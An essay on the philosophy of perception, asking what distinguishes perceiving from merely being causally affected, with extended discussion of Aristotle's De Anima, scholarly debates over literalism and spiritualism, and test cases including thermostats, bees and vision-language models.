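# What distinguishes perceiving from merely responding to a cause

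## What perceiving is supposed to add to being affected

Perception is the taking in of one's surroundings through the senses, such as seeing a tree, hearing a bell or smelling smoke. It requires a causal process. When someone sees a tree, light travels from the tree to the eye and changes the retina, which then changes the brain. But causal processes occur throughout nature, and most don't lead to anything that anyone would call perceiving. The sun warms a stone, for example, but few people think the stone perceives the sun.

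Perceiving a thing must therefore take more than being affected by it. In the fourth century BC, Aristotle asked in *On the Soul* what smelling is besides being affected by a smell. Later writers have tried to explain the difference by the kind of causal chain involved, the function of the sense organ, the perceiver's movements, or consciousness. The question now arises for machines too, since a computer with a camera can label a tree, and people disagree about whether anything in that system sees it.

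### Some terms

A mere causal response is a change in a system caused by something outside it, and the term implies nothing else about the system. The stone's warming is an example.

The distal object is the thing in the environment, such as a tree or a bell. The proximal stimulus is the energy or matter that reaches the sensor, such as the light falling on a retina or a camera chip. Different distal objects can produce nearly the same proximal stimulus. For example, a good photograph of a tree may send the eye nearly the same light as the tree does. Transduction converts a proximal stimulus into a signal of another kind. The usual example, which also appears in Dilworth's *A reflexive dispositional analysis of mechanistic perception* (2006), is the eye, which takes in radiant energy and sends electrical impulses along the optic nerve.

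A representation is a state that presents things as being some way and can therefore be accurate or inaccurate. To tell whether a state represents, we can look for the possibility of error. A stone that gets hotter than its neighbours in the sun has not made an error. A thermostat with a lamp shining on it is harder to judge. It leaves a cold room unheated, and one could call this a false reading or just say that the device is in the wrong place. In *Perception*, Burge distinguishes perceptual representation from representation in the information-theoretic sense, and he calls a useful, reliable state that falls short of representing "sensory registration".

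The terms form, matter and alteration come from Aristotle. The matter of a house is its stones, bricks and timbers, and its form is what makes them a shelter. A quality such as redness also counts as a form. Alteration is a change of quality, as when something cold becomes hot. Aristotle lists it as one kind of change, along with movement from place to place, growth and shrinkage.

### Nine cases

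The person looking at a tree is a fixed point. An account on which that person fails to perceive the tree has gone wrong somewhere. Nine further cases, some easy and some not, will serve as tests:

- A stone lies in the sun and grows warm.
- A plant stands in the same sun and grows warm too.
- The air around something odorous takes on its smell.
- A thermostat turns on the heating when the room cools.
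- A bacterium swims up a sugar gradient, towards where the sugar is more concentrated.
- A bee finds a flower and carries food back to the nest.
- A person with blindsight, whose damaged visual cortex leaves them reporting no sight in part of the visual field, guesses correctly about objects there far more often than chance would allow.
- A vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text, receives a photograph of a tree and outputs the word "tree".
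- A robot steers by a live camera, so that each turn of its wheels changes the next picture.

The stone and the scented air clearly do not perceive. The plant is a less clear case, because it does more than get warm. The Genevan naturalist Charles Bonnet reported in 1779 that the stem of a potted plant laid on its side bends back to the vertical as it grows. In *Plants Sense. But Only Animals Perceive*, Mohan Matthen explains that certain cells contain small bodies that settle when the stem tilts, which makes the cell send out an ionic signal that starts the turn. This mechanism has a receptor and a transducer, so Matthen concludes that plants do sense. He still denies that they perceive, because nothing in the process requires the plant to treat gravity as something outside itself.

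The thermostat has a very simple sensor too. *The Road to Wanting*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, explains that the simplest kind contains two thin strips of different metals welded together. Heat makes the strips expand by different amounts, so the pair bends, and at a certain curvature it trips a switch. No number in the device stands for the temperature.

The bacterium can reach the sugar using only readings taken at its body's surface, without needing to know where the sugar is. Matthen compares it to a person who tracks down a bad smell in the kitchen by sniffing, moving, sniffing again and continuing wherever the smell is stronger. A bee seems to do something different when it collects food from a distant place and brings it home, so Matthen credits bees with impressions of things as distinct from themselves. He says it is still somewhat controversial whether they also carry a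 full map of their surroundings.

It is not obvious what the distal object would be for the vision-language model. The model receives an array of numbers. A camera transduced the light, perhaps years earlier, and the tree may no longer be standing. The robot has its surroundings in front of it, but one can ask which part of the machine would be the perceiver. *Physical AI* (2026) treats the vision-language model inside a robot as one component of a perception system that also needs physical sensing, geometric estimation, measurement and memory.

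### What a criterion has to do

A criterion for perceiving can give a necessary condition, which every perceiver meets, or a sufficient one, which guarantees that whatever meets it perceives. Many proposals give only a necessary condition. Dilworth takes it as common ground that perceiving requires working sense organs or sensors, and that having them is not enough. A necessary condition is still useful because it can rule out the stone as a perceiver.

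The criterion should also sort the clear cases correctly, but it is hard to agree on which cases are clear. On Dilworth's theory, an organism or device perceives a thing if and only if the thing causes it, through a sensor, to acquire a disposition towards that thing. By this test, a camera that reads a speeding car's number plate, looks up the owner and posts the fine does perceive, while a security camera that only records does not. Dilworth accepts this, but he concedes that such bureaucratic systems may not be the best intuitive examples and offers instead a gallery alarm that traps the burglar behind steel shutters. Intuitions about speed cameras are probably not firm enough to refute the theory, though some readers will think they do. It seems better to accept what a theory implies about such cases if it does well elsewhere.

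A subtler failure is to explain perceiving in terms that already assume it. Words like "notice" and "observe" do this, and a model can too. *Using AI Methods to Evaluate a Minimal Model for Perception* (2019) tried to distinguish perception from sensation by building a network of very simple agents and asking when the network amounts to a single agent. The agents start with yes-or-no "experiences", so the model can be relevant to how a group of small experiencers makes up a large one, but hardly to what it takes to experience anything. The paper claims only to give some necessary conditions for agency.

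Matthen's definition avoids the same charge because he can explain its terms without using the word "perceiving". He holds that a subject perceives a thing when it senses the thing as distinct from itself. He takes sensing to be the capacity to be in states that arise through distinct receptors and transducers, vary with circumstances and have the biological function of triggering the organism's normal response. To sense a thing as distinct is, roughly, to place it in a space that also contains one's own body. One may still doubt that this is what perceiving is.

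Finally, an outside observer must be able to check whether a system meets the criterion, for example by examining its internals or by varying the stimulus and observing the response. A condition that only the perceiver could confirm would not help us assess a bee, which cannot report, or a language model, whose reports are whatever its training has made likely.

The criterion also should not settle other questions by accident, such as whether a system is conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be that system. A mood can be conscious without being a perception of anything, and the person with blindsight may perceive without consciousness. Philosophers who deny that perception can be unconscious may be right, but building their claim into the definition would hide the fact that they have to argue for it.

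Whether the system thinks is a separate question from whether it perceives. Aristotle distinguished the two on the grounds that all animals perceive but only a few think. He added that one can think falsely, whereas sight is hardly ever wrong about colour. The second point is doubtful, since lighting can mislead us about an object's colour, but the first has held up fairly well.

### "Machine perception"

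Engineers use the word "perception" more freely. In the established field of machine perception, it covers more or less any processing of sensor data. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with people, define perception as the ability to "extract and process sensory information from the environment". They state that their categories concern what a system accomplishes, not how. *From Perception to Cognition* (2025), a survey of models that combine images with language, defines perceiving more narrowly for those models, as accurately extracting the relevant visual information from an image and encoding it in a meaningful form.

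Such definitions help engineers decide where to start repairing a model that fails. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) uses "perceptual failure" for cases where the evidence a model extracts from an image leaves out what the decision depends on, and "process failure" for cases where the evidence is there but the answer does not follow from it.

A definition that starts from "sensory information" doesn't settle the philosophical question, because it assumes that the system has senses in the relevant meaning. Two decades ago, Dilworth similarly complained that nearly everyone in the field assumed that perceiving is the processing of meaningful information, though nobody had an uncontroversial account, in purely natural terms, of what makes information meaningful. Some engineers are wary too. *Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?* (2026) treats it as an open problem whether a model that labels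 something a cat sees a cat. *Generalist Open-World Temporal Perception* (2026) lists a self-driving car and a humanoid robot among perceivers, along with a bat, a dog and a person, but warns that testing systems through language risks confusing verbal description with perception.

### Everything perceives, or nothing but our interest does the sorting

Some philosophers would stop the inquiry here, because they hold that everything that undergoes an effect perceives to some degree. Aristotle reports related views among earlier thinkers. He says that Thales gave the magnet a soul because it moves iron, and that Empedocles made the soul out of the elements and counted each element as soul, so that we see earth by means of earth. The modern argument starts from the premise that nature shows no sharp break between atoms and animals. If animals perceive, then either their perceiving is nothing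 beyond the action and reaction of particles, which seems to leave perceiving out altogether, or that action and reaction is already a rudimentary form of perception. Alfred North Whitehead based a metaphysics on the second option. A defender need not say that a stone sees the sun as a person does, only that the difference is one of degree and that nothing miraculous had to happen when eyes evolved.

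The premise is plausible, but the conclusion does not follow. There is no sharp line between puddles and lakes, but a dry road is neither. Aristotle also objected that Empedocles and his allies never properly accounted for error. If perceiving is like meeting like, then either whatever seems so is so, or error is contact with something unlike, and he rejected both options. The same objection applies to the stone, because its warming cannot be mistaken.

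This answer may also appeal partly because of grammar. Verbs of perception take an object, so it is easy to move from "the plant is sensitive to darkness" to "the plant perceives darkness". Matthen calls this move fallacious. Darkness might simply make an organism sleepy, without the organism sensing that it is dark. Even if we grant that the stone perceives very slightly, we still need to say what the bee has so much more of, which is the original question.

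The opposite answer is that we draw the distinction ourselves, by using "perceives" for causal processes that interest us in a particular way. This is somewhat plausible, at least for machines. Dilworth mentions the common view that no device literally perceives anything and that people merely use devices to extend their own senses. He leaves room for the possibility that talk of machines perceiving depends on human interests even if animal perception is a natural kind.

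Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) offers the best material for this answer, though its subject is belief. Dennett describes a strategy for predicting behaviour, the "intentional stance": treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. The strategy works on people and clams, and modestly on thermostats, which will turn off the boiler as soon as they "believe" the room is warm enough. Dennett finds "no magic moment" between the thermostat and us, only a gradual increase in how closely a system's states are tied to particular things in the world. A simple thermostat's control unit could equally well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so very little about its states is specific to heat. If it were given an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, an ear and some knowledge of geography,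 fewer and fewer other jobs would suit it.

Dennett holds that we choose whether to adopt the stance, but that its success or failure is an objective fact, so belief does not depend only on the observer. We could explain why a lectern stays where it is by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This description predicts nothing we did not already know, so the lectern does not count as a believer. He argues that Martians who could calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street would still miss something real if they failed to see that countless different finger movements would have placed the same order for shares.

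If that is right about belief, it is hard to see why perceiving should be any more a matter of taste. Our interest in some things proves worthwhile and our interest in others does not, presumably because of something about the things themselves. Dennett's version still counts the thermostat as a minimal case. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) thinks it should not. Counting the thermostat would mean saying that at noon it closed its switch because it "perceived" that the temperature was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be 65, and thought that closing the switch would raise it.

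Bennett's remedy is what he calls the unity condition, which permits talk of wants and thoughts only where it brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose an animal waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it meets a trace of a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, and talk of wants and thoughts adds nothing. Now suppose another animal gets food in many settings by many different movements, and the only description that fits every episode is that the animal could do something to get food and did it. Here, talk of wants and thoughts picks out a pattern that a list of triggers would miss. The thermostat is like the first animal, as an observer can establish by experiment. However, Bennett's condition governs wants and thoughts, and perceiving may need less, since an animal with one kind of food and one way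 of eating it might still see its food.

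## Aristotle on perceiving as a special kind of being affected

Aristotle begins his general account of perception in *On the Soul* (*De Anima*) II.5. He first says that perceiving consists in being changed and affected, since it seems to be some sort of alteration, which puts it in the same broad class as the warming of a stone. He still uses these words at the end of the chapter but means something different by them, though scholars disagree about how different.

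### Why the senses do not perceive themselves

Aristotle begins by reporting other people's views. Some held that perceiving is a way of being affected, and some held that like is affected by like. He then asks why, if both are true, an eye doesn't perceive itself all the time, with no outside object. If we see earth by means of earth, as Empedocles held, then we perceive things because we are like them, and nothing is more like an eye than that eye itself.

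Aristotle holds that a sense is a potentiality, a capacity that something else has to bring into use, and not yet an actuality, which is the capacity in use. Similarly, firewood does not set itself alight but needs an actual fire to light it.

To explain what the object does to the perceiver, Aristotle refers back to *On Generation and Corruption*, his work on how the elements interact. There he argued that one thing can affect another only if their qualities belong to the same range but differ within it. Whiteness cannot act on a line, because they have no range in common, and a hot thing cannot heat something equally hot. When fire heats something cold, it makes the cold thing like itself. The old sayings about likeness were therefore each half right, because what is affected is unlike the agent beforehand and like it afterwards. In the same way, the perceiver is potentially what the object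 actually is, and becomes like the object in perceiving it. Someone who sees a red apple was potentially red beforehand, in a sense that Aristotle still has to explain.

Burnyeat (2002), in *De Anima II 5*, points out that this scheme also explains why Aristotle trusts sight about colour. If only something actually red can make a perceiver red in the relevant way, what we see must match what caused us to see it. This leaves very little room for mistakes, which is close to Aristotle's own complaint against Empedocles. The theory does allow for some inaccuracy. Aristotle thought that animals with hard eyes are bad at telling colours apart, and Burnyeat takes this to mean that they do see an orange thing, but as less distinctly orange than it is.

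Aristotle then says that he has been speaking too simply about potentiality and actuality. His account up to this point in the chapter would make seeing red the same kind of event as getting warm.

### A child, a literate adult and someone reading

Aristotle illustrates his distinctions with knowledge of letters. A child who cannot yet read is potentially a knower of letters because human beings can learn them. A literate adult is potentially a knower in another way, because she can use her knowledge whenever she likes. Someone who is recognising a particular letter A knows in the fullest sense. Aristotle similarly says that a boy and a grown man are each potentially a general, but in different senses.

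Commentators call the condition of a child who cannot yet read first potentiality, and that of a literate adult second potentiality. The child becomes literate by gradually replacing ignorance with knowledge. When the adult picks up a book and reads, her literacy is not replaced, because she is still literate while she reads.

Aristotle also distinguishes two senses of being affected. In one, a thing is affected when its contrary destroys it. The other is more like preservation: something that actually has a quality acts on something that potentially has it, and the thing acted on keeps its potentiality. Aristotle says that when a person goes from having knowledge to using it, this is either no alteration at all or a different kind of alteration. He calls this transition an "advance into itself" and compares it to a builder starting to build.

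Aristotle then partly revises what he said about learning. A pupil loses her ignorance, but she also develops a capacity that belongs to her nature, so learning isn't mere destruction. Burnyeat therefore finds that "alteration" covers three things: replacing a quality with a contrary one, developing a capacity that completes a thing's nature, and beginning to use such a capacity.

Animals have their senses from birth. The change that corresponds to learning happens in the embryo, so seeing corresponds to reading, not to learning how to read. But a literate person can think about letters at will, whereas seeing red requires something red to be there and act on the eye. Burnyeat thinks this is why Aristotle still describes perceiving as being affected, even though Aristotle says that is not a good way to describe using knowledge.

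### Fire heating air, and an eye seeing red

When a fire heats cold air, the air loses its coldness and, with it, its potentiality to become warm. The warmth it gains is its own, so if the fire goes out, the air stays warm until something cools it.

The heating also changes what can affect the air next. Roreitner (2025), in *Accounting for Receptivity*, illustrates this with a stone that a sauna has heated from 20°C to 80°C. It now takes less heating to bring the stone to the temperature of 90°C water, and more cooling to bring it to that of a –200°C liquid. If the sauna's air is at 80°C, it can no longer affect the stone.

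Now suppose someone looks at a red apple. She loses nothing she needs for seeing, and she gains the actual seeing of red, which is her capacity in use. The red she sees is still the apple's. When somebody takes the apple away, she stops seeing it, though she may remember it or have an after-image, and her capacity is left as it was. Seeing red also doesn't leave her in a state closer to some colours than to others. In Roreitner's example, someone who has just seen a blue thing finds it no harder to see a yellow one and no easier to see a purple one.

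This isn't quite true of real eyes, which adapt when we stare at a colour for a while. In the introduction to the same book, *The Unmoved Causes of Receptivity* (2025), Roreitner allows for this by saying that Aristotle is defining only the basic act of perceiving, and that sensory adaptation is one of many further things that happen in perceptual experience. That seems a fair reply, but it means we can't check the claim simply by testing someone's eyes.

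### Does the eye turn red?

In papers going back to 1974, the historian of philosophy Richard Sorabji argued that Aristotle has an ordinary bodily alteration in mind. As Burnyeat describes this view, a scientist with the right instruments could find red in the eye of someone seeing red, record sounds inside a listener's ear, and measure a rise in temperature in someone feeling warmth.

This reading fits the first part of the chapter well. (The chapter runs from 416b32 to 418a6, where the numbers and letters give the page, column and line in a standard edition.) At 416b33–35 Aristotle reports that perception seems to be an alteration. At 417a14–20 he says that we can speak for now as if being affected, being changed and being active were the same, and then states the rule that the unlike becomes like.

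Burnyeat replies that the reading ignores what Aristotle says after his preliminary answer. At 417b2–7 Aristotle distinguishes the destruction of a quality from the preservation of a capacity. At 417b16–19 he groups perceiving with the use of knowledge, which belongs with preservation. At 418a1–3 he says to keep using "affected" and "altered" for want of better words, but to understand them in light of these distinctions. Ordinary alteration replaces one quality with another from the same range, so it is the kind of change Aristotle contrasts with perceiving. Even if something in the eye did go from green to red, that would not be the alteration he is talking about.

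A supporter of the bodily reading can answer that the eye doesn't lose a contrary colour when it takes on red, because the inside of the eye is transparent. Aristotle says this in later chapters, where he also says that the ear contains still air. Burnyeat objects that II.5 doesn't mention the neutrality of the sense organs, which first comes up in II.8, and that we should not use later details about the organs to interpret an earlier chapter.

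I think Burnyeat is right that perceiving, as II.5 describes it, is not ordinary alteration. But he also holds that perceiving, for Aristotle, involves no material process, only a body in a suitable standing condition, and he counts it as evidence that the chapter mentions no such process. This second claim is much less well supported, because if II.5 comes too early and is too general to discuss the transparency of the eye, its omission of bodily processes is not much evidence either.

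Others have resisted the stronger claim too. *Taste and Smell* argues that Aristotle treats perceiving as he treats anger, fear and desire, as an inseparably bodily and psychological process. Roreitner's *Complete Passive Activity* (2025) takes II.5 to leave the question open. Feeling cold cannot consist in becoming cold, but the chapter doesn't rule out that a hand cools while it feels, and Roreitner finds it hard to believe that Aristotle thought otherwise about temperature. According to Roreitner, Sorabji himself later adopted Burnyeat's reading of the kind of "being affected" that II.5 describes. One can accept that reading and still think that the eye turns red, if the evidence comes from elsewhere, chiefly from Aristotle's remarks about receiving form without matter.

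### Seeing a thing and still seeming to see it

Roreitner thinks both sides have overlooked a problem about time. Seeing is complete at every moment: whenever you are seeing an apple, you have also already seen it. But a stone being heated from 20°C to 80°C has not yet reached 80°C. In Roreitner's example of holding a snowball, your hand may keep getting colder, but you can feel the same coldness the whole time, so the feeling can't consist in the gradual cooling.

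If seeing is complete, the perceiver is like the object from the first moment. But according to *On Generation and Corruption*, a thing cannot go on affecting something that has already become like it. An eye that turned red in the ordinary way would therefore be like the stone at 80°C. The apple could no longer act on it, so the eye would be blind to red. It would also stay red after the apple had gone. There would then be no obvious difference between looking at the apple and having an after-image of it, since in both cases the person would have something red in her.

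The solution Roreitner finds in II.5 is that perceiving is a "complete passive activity". It is passive because the object acts on the perceiver for as long as the perceiving lasts, and complete because this action fulfils the perceiver's capacity without using it up. Building a house doesn't use up the builder's skill either, but the builder isn't taking anything in. A stone in a sauna takes in heat, but the heat becomes a quality of the stone. Someone who sees a red apple has the red only while the apple is acting on her, and never as a quality of her own. An after-image is therefore not a case of perceiving, because the likeness remains after the apple has stopped acting.

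*Complete Passive Activity* contrasts seeing an apple with burning firewood. Once the wood has caught, its burning has nothing more to do with the fire that lit it, whereas the seeing remains *of the apple* throughout.

Burnyeat instead takes preservation in the key passage to describe the step from not seeing to seeing. He thinks Aristotle deliberately leaves the completeness of seeing out of II.5 because the chapter belongs to his physics, which studies change. Part of the dispute is over the Greek word *hypo* at 417b3, where Aristotle says that the potential thing is preserved "by" the actual one. Roreitner takes the word in its usual sense, as introducing an agent, here the perceived object. On the rival reading, it introduces the state that the change leads to. That reading would fit a builder starting work as well as an eye starting to see, and Roreitner objects that it would leave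 nothing truly passive. Burnyeat keeps the outside cause because he thinks it makes perception objective, but he has to bring it in from a later passage.

Roreitner's reading seems better to me, mainly because it explains why the object has to keep acting after perception starts. But it distinguishes seeing from having an after-image by what is happening between the person and the apple, so it doesn't guarantee that she could tell which she was having. It also doesn't explain how an organ takes on a colour without keeping it. Roreitner accepts this, and describes II.5 as stating what a full account of perception would have to provide.

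### A thermostat doing its job

The thermostat with the bending metal strip fits Aristotle's stages surprisingly well. Two strips of metal in a workshop could become a thermostat. A finished thermostat in a warm room can switch on the heating but isn't doing so. When the room cools, it switches the heating on. Doing this doesn't use up its capacity, and it needs an outside cause to do it, just as an eye needs one to see. If perceiving were only the exercise of a developed capacity, the thermostat would perceive the cold.

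Aristotle himself applies the scheme outside perception, to the natural movements of earth, air, fire and water (*Physics* VIII.4). Air trapped under water, for example, already has the capacity to rise, and it rises when nothing holds it down. Roreitner notes that Aristotle only calls these cases similar, and that the elements get their capacities by turning from one substance into another, whereas a pupil who learns remains the same person. But that difference concerns how the capacity is acquired, and rising air still exercises a capacity without perceiving anything.

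Passivity excludes some of these cases. A plant that feeds is exercising a natural capacity, and this helps preserve it, but the plant makes the food like itself rather than becoming like the food. Rising air doesn't become like anything. The thermostat is harder to exclude, because its strip takes on the temperature of the room.

The thermostat's strip gets cold by ordinary alteration. It loses heat, and it would stay cold for a little while if someone carried it into a warmer room. But the hand that holds the snowball gets colder too, and we said that feeling the cold was something other than this cooling. A defender of the thermostat can likewise distinguish the switch's being closed from the strip's cooling, since the switch stays closed while the strip gets colder and opens when the room has warmed up. A closed switch may not be *like* the cold in any interesting way, but if the eye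 doesn't literally turn red, it isn't yet clear how someone seeing red is like the apple either.

An Aristotelian could also require the capacity to complete the thing's own nature, as sight does for an animal. The thermostat's function comes from the people who made it, so this requirement would exclude it, but only because of where its capacity came from. Whether that should matter is a question about functions in general.

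A mirror is a problem for Roreitner's version in particular. It shows red only while the apple is in front of it, the red is never the mirror's own, and afterwards it can show blue just as well. Roreitner raises a similar question about the air between the apple and the eye, which colours also affect, and looks for the answer in later chapters of *On the Soul*. There Aristotle describes perceiving as discriminating, which means picking out the quality an object has from the others in the same range that it could have had. A mirror doesn't seem to do this, but a thermostat arguably does, though it only separates rooms that are cold enough from rooms that are not.

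## Receiving the form of a thing without its matter

After five chapters on the separate senses, Aristotle says in *On the Soul* II.12 that every sense can receive the perceptible forms of things "without the matter", as wax receives the mark of a signet ring without the iron or gold. This formula seems too easy to satisfy. A stone feels nothing, but the sun warms it without any of the sun entering it, so in one obvious sense the stone also receives a form without matter.

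### The wax, the proportion and the plant

Aristotle explains that the wax takes on a gold or bronze mark, but not as gold or bronze. In the same way, a thing with a colour, flavour or sound acts on the relevant sense "as such and such and according to proportion" (424a17–24). The Greek word for proportion is *logos*, which can also mean an account or definition. On the traditional interpretation, he means that honey acts on taste because it is sweet, not because it is honey. However, Roreitner (2025) points out in *Reception of Forms without the Matter and Its Unmoved Causes* that this seems true of every change of quality. For example, a stove heats a kettle because it is hot, not because it is a stove.

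Aristotle then separates the sense from its organ. The eye is a body with a size, but sight is a proportion and capacity of the eye and has no size. He uses this to explain why very strong stimuli disable a sense. They upset the organ's balance, he says, much as striking a lyre's strings too hard puts them out of tune.

Aristotle thinks plants have souls, since they feed, grow and reproduce, but he denies that they perceive, even though they get warm and cold. He explains that they have no "mean" and no principle able to receive the forms of perceptible things, and so are affected "with the matter" (424b1–3). Since the sun heats a living plant just as it heats a person, anyone who explains the wax comparison also has to explain what the plant lacks.

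### The eye takes on the colour

Literalism is Sorabji's view, shared by Stephen Everson, that the eye of someone seeing red turns red. Empedocles had thought that particles stream off things and enter the sense organs through pores. On the literalist reading, Aristotle holds instead that the organ takes on the object's quality without taking in any of its matter, as wax takes the shape of a ring but none of its gold. Everson says that a plant in the sun, by contrast, takes in warm material from outside and doesn't receive the form of heat at all.

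The philosopher Victor Caston distinguishes two versions of literalism. Aristotle thought that the colour of a solid thing depends on how much transparent material lies at its surface, which depends on the thing's proportions of fire and earth. According to Everson, the jelly of the eye comes to have the same make-up, so when you look at a wisteria, the jelly becomes violet in the way that the flower is violet. Sorabji thinks that the eye is violet in the way that the sea is blue. The sea is transparent and has no colour of its own, but it takes one on from elsewhere, and anyone can see it. Both versions imply that "violet" is true of the eye in the same sense as it is true of the flower. Caston compares the word "infertile", which means the same thing applied to a man or a woman, although what makes it true is different.

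His main objection is that literalism puts replicas of perceived things inside the perceiver. In *On the Soul* I.5, Aristotle ridicules Empedocles for implying that we would need a stone in the soul to know a stone. In III.8 he says that the stone isn't in the soul, only its form. If part of me becomes red in exactly the sense that the apple is red, there are now two red things, which looks like the kind of copying Aristotle found absurd.

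Sorabji replies that the stone is an example about thinking, and that perceiving works differently. Caston answers that Aristotle discusses perceiving and knowing side by side in both chapters. If Aristotle had allowed replicas in perceiving but not in knowing, Empedocles could have escaped the criticism in the same way, by claiming replicas only for the perception of the elements. This argument seems fairly persuasive, although Aristotle's examples are stones, human beings and goodness, never colours, so a literalist could still disagree.

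A replica also wouldn't explain much. Aristotle's pupil Theophrastus complained that Empedocles explained hearing by putting something like a bell inside the ear. If we hear the outer sound by means of an inner one, we still need to explain how we hear the inner one. A red patch in the eye would leave the same problem for sight. Replicas also make it hard to explain how we tell white from black. Aristotle says that one undivided thing has to be aware of both at once, and one undivided thing can't be both white and black. Different parts of the eye could take on different colours, but whatever compares the colours would still need to have both.

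### Nothing happens except the seeing

Burnyeat avoids replicas by denying that the organ changes materially. Critics call his view spiritualism, after Aquinas's phrase "spiritual change". On this reading, the matter left out is the perceiver's. The colour appears to her, but no material in her eye takes it on. To receive warmth without matter is to become warm without *really* becoming warm, which is just to feel warmth. A plant in the sun really becomes warm, in both form and matter. The wax illustrates likeness in form without likeness in matter.

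Aristotle's example of the wax is awkward for Burnyeat, because wax has to change shape to take the mark of the ring. Burnyeat can reply that we shouldn't press a comparison too far, but Aristotle's other works are a larger difficulty for him. In *Generation of Animals* V.1, Aristotle says that blue eyes contain less fluid than dark ones and see badly by day, because light and visible objects move them too much, both as fluid and as transparent. He adds that seeing is the change in the eye as transparent, not as fluid. So the fluid does change when we see, even though seeing is not that change.

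Thomas Johansen, whose view is close to Burnyeat's, suggests translating the phrase as "as fluid, or rather as transparent". Caston finds this very strained, and argues that the remark about what seeing is would have little point if objects affected the eye in only one of the two ways. He also observes that a builder has to hammer and saw to exercise a skill he already has, so Aristotle's distinction between using a capacity and ordinary alteration doesn't rule out ordinary alterations when someone uses a capacity.

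Burnyeat can still insist that such changes merely accompany perceiving. But in the first chapter of *On the Soul*, Aristotle lists perceiving, along with anger and desire, among the things the soul doesn't do without the body. Soon afterwards he says that the body undergoes something along with anger, fear and joy. This is hard to read as a theory in which an eye need only be in good condition to see, with nothing else happening in it.

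### Is Aristotle's theory still credible?

In "Is an Aristotelian Philosophy of Mind Still Credible?", first delivered in 1983 and published in 1992, Burnyeat argues that we can no longer believe Aristotle's account of perception. On Burnyeat's reading, Aristotle takes it as a basic fact of nature that a colour can make a suitable animal aware of it, and no underlying process explains how. Since Descartes, we have thought of matter as having no life or awareness built into it, so we want an explanation of how living and conscious things arise. Burnyeat concludes that we can only junk Aristotle's philosophy of mind. Caston compares the theory, on this reading, to the belief that a quartz crystal brings clarity of mind without any mechanism for doing so.

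Burnyeat was arguing against people who had claimed Aristotle as a forerunner of functionalism. Functionalists hold that something is a pain or a perception because of its role, meaning what typically causes it and what it causes in turn. Different materials could fill the same role, as springs and quartz oscillators can both run a clock. But some material process has to fill it, and on Burnyeat's reading Aristotle doesn't provide one.

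Martha Nussbaum and Hilary Putnam replied in "Changing Aristotle's Mind". They agree that, for Aristotle, we can't explain perception from the bottom up, by starting with the behaviour of the materials, but they argue that a material change could still accompany or realise perceiving. They also point out that *On the Soul* is mainly about the soul, while Aristotle's shorter works on the senses, sleep and memory deal with what body and soul do together. That would explain why he says so little about the eye's physiology in *On the Soul*.

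Caston adds that material explanations of life and experience were available to Aristotle long before Descartes. Anaximander and Empedocles had already held that living things arose from lifeless matter, and Democritus had explained sensory experience by the shapes and movements of atoms. Aristotle criticised Democritus for leaving out purposes, but he kept material causes in his own explanations. For example, he says that front teeth fall out both because it is better that they do and because their material makes it inevitable.

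So Burnyeat's verdict depends on the weakest part of his reading, the claim that Aristotle recognised no bodily process in perception. If we reject that claim, much of Aristotle's theory is still false, since nobody now thinks that colours are mixtures of white and black, but it is false in the ordinary way that old science is false. Aristotle's belief that animals perceive by means of bodily changes does not by itself make him a functionalist, since many people who reject functionalism believe that too.

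### The same ratio in other materials

Caston's own proposal starts from the word *logos*. Greek musicians knew that stopping a string halfway raises its note by an octave, so they could express the interval as the ratio 2:1. Aristotle extended this idea to the other senses. He thought colours come from white and black in definite ratios, and flavours from sweet and bitter.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that crimson is three parts white to two parts black, and that someone looks at a crimson cloth. On the literalist view, white and black come to be present in her eye in the ratio 3:2, so the eye is crimson. On Caston's view, the same ratio comes to be present between some other pair of contraries, perhaps the viscous and the runny. A surgeon who looked into the eye would then find jelly of a certain thickness and nothing crimson. If the person then looked at a colour with equal parts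 of white and black, the thickness would change to match the ratio 1:1. Similarly, the proportions in a gramophone record's groove correspond to those in the music, although the groove makes no sound by itself.

As evidence, Caston cites a passage in *On Memory* where Aristotle asks how we can think about things that are large and far away. Aristotle answers that a smaller change inside us has the same proportions as they do. A full-size replica could not fit inside us. The passage shows that Aristotle could think in terms of shared proportions, but it concerns memory and thought, so Caston has to assume that perception works similarly.

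On this reading, the organ takes on the object's ratio without the particular pair of contraries that embodies it in the object. A plant can't do this. When the sun heats it, hot and cold in the plant take on the sun's ratio, and the plant simply gets hot.

Caston draws more from the wax analogy than the literalists do. A signet pressed into wax leaves a seal, which gives a document the authority of the signet's owner, while a stick pressed into clay leaves only a dent. The wax doesn't become a second signet that could seal further letters. It receives the signet by copying something else, the contours of the metal, just as the eye receives crimson by copying a ratio.

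Roreitner objects that "as such and such" would more naturally refer to the colour itself than to some further feature of it, such as its ratio. Caston's theory also has trouble with Aristotle's rule that one thing can affect another only if their qualities belong to the same range. Crimson and thickness don't, so Caston needs something in the eye that converts one into the other. Real sense organs do convert their stimuli, which counts in favour of the theory but doesn't show that Aristotle held it.

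Caston treats receiving form without matter as necessary for perceiving but not sufficient, since he accepts that wax does this and perceives nothing. If he is right, we can explain why plants don't perceive, because they don't receive form without matter, but we still don't know what an eye has that wax lacks.

### What the heated plant fails to receive

Roreitner raises the same objection to literalism, spiritualism and Caston's view. Aristotle says that plants have no principle able to receive the forms of perceptible things, but a plant in the sun surely does receive the form of heat. If it lets in warm air, as the literalists say, the air warms it. Burnyeat says that receiving a form just means becoming like the thing that has it, and the plant becomes like the sun in being hot. On Caston's view, the plant receives the form of heat without converting it. Defenders of all three views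 therefore have to read Aristotle's sentence as saying that plants can't receive forms *without the matter*, though it doesn't contain those last three words.

Medieval readers did much the same. Thomas Aquinas, in his thirteenth-century commentary, says that plants lack the balance of hot, cold, wet and dry that an organ of touch requires, and therefore have no principle that can receive forms without matter. The question mattered because his contemporaries also studied *On Plants*, which they believed to be Aristotle's. It reports that Anaxagoras and Empedocles credited plants with pleasure and pain, and it denies that plants have sensation. An account on which warm plants feel warmth would have contradicted the position they thought he had defended there.

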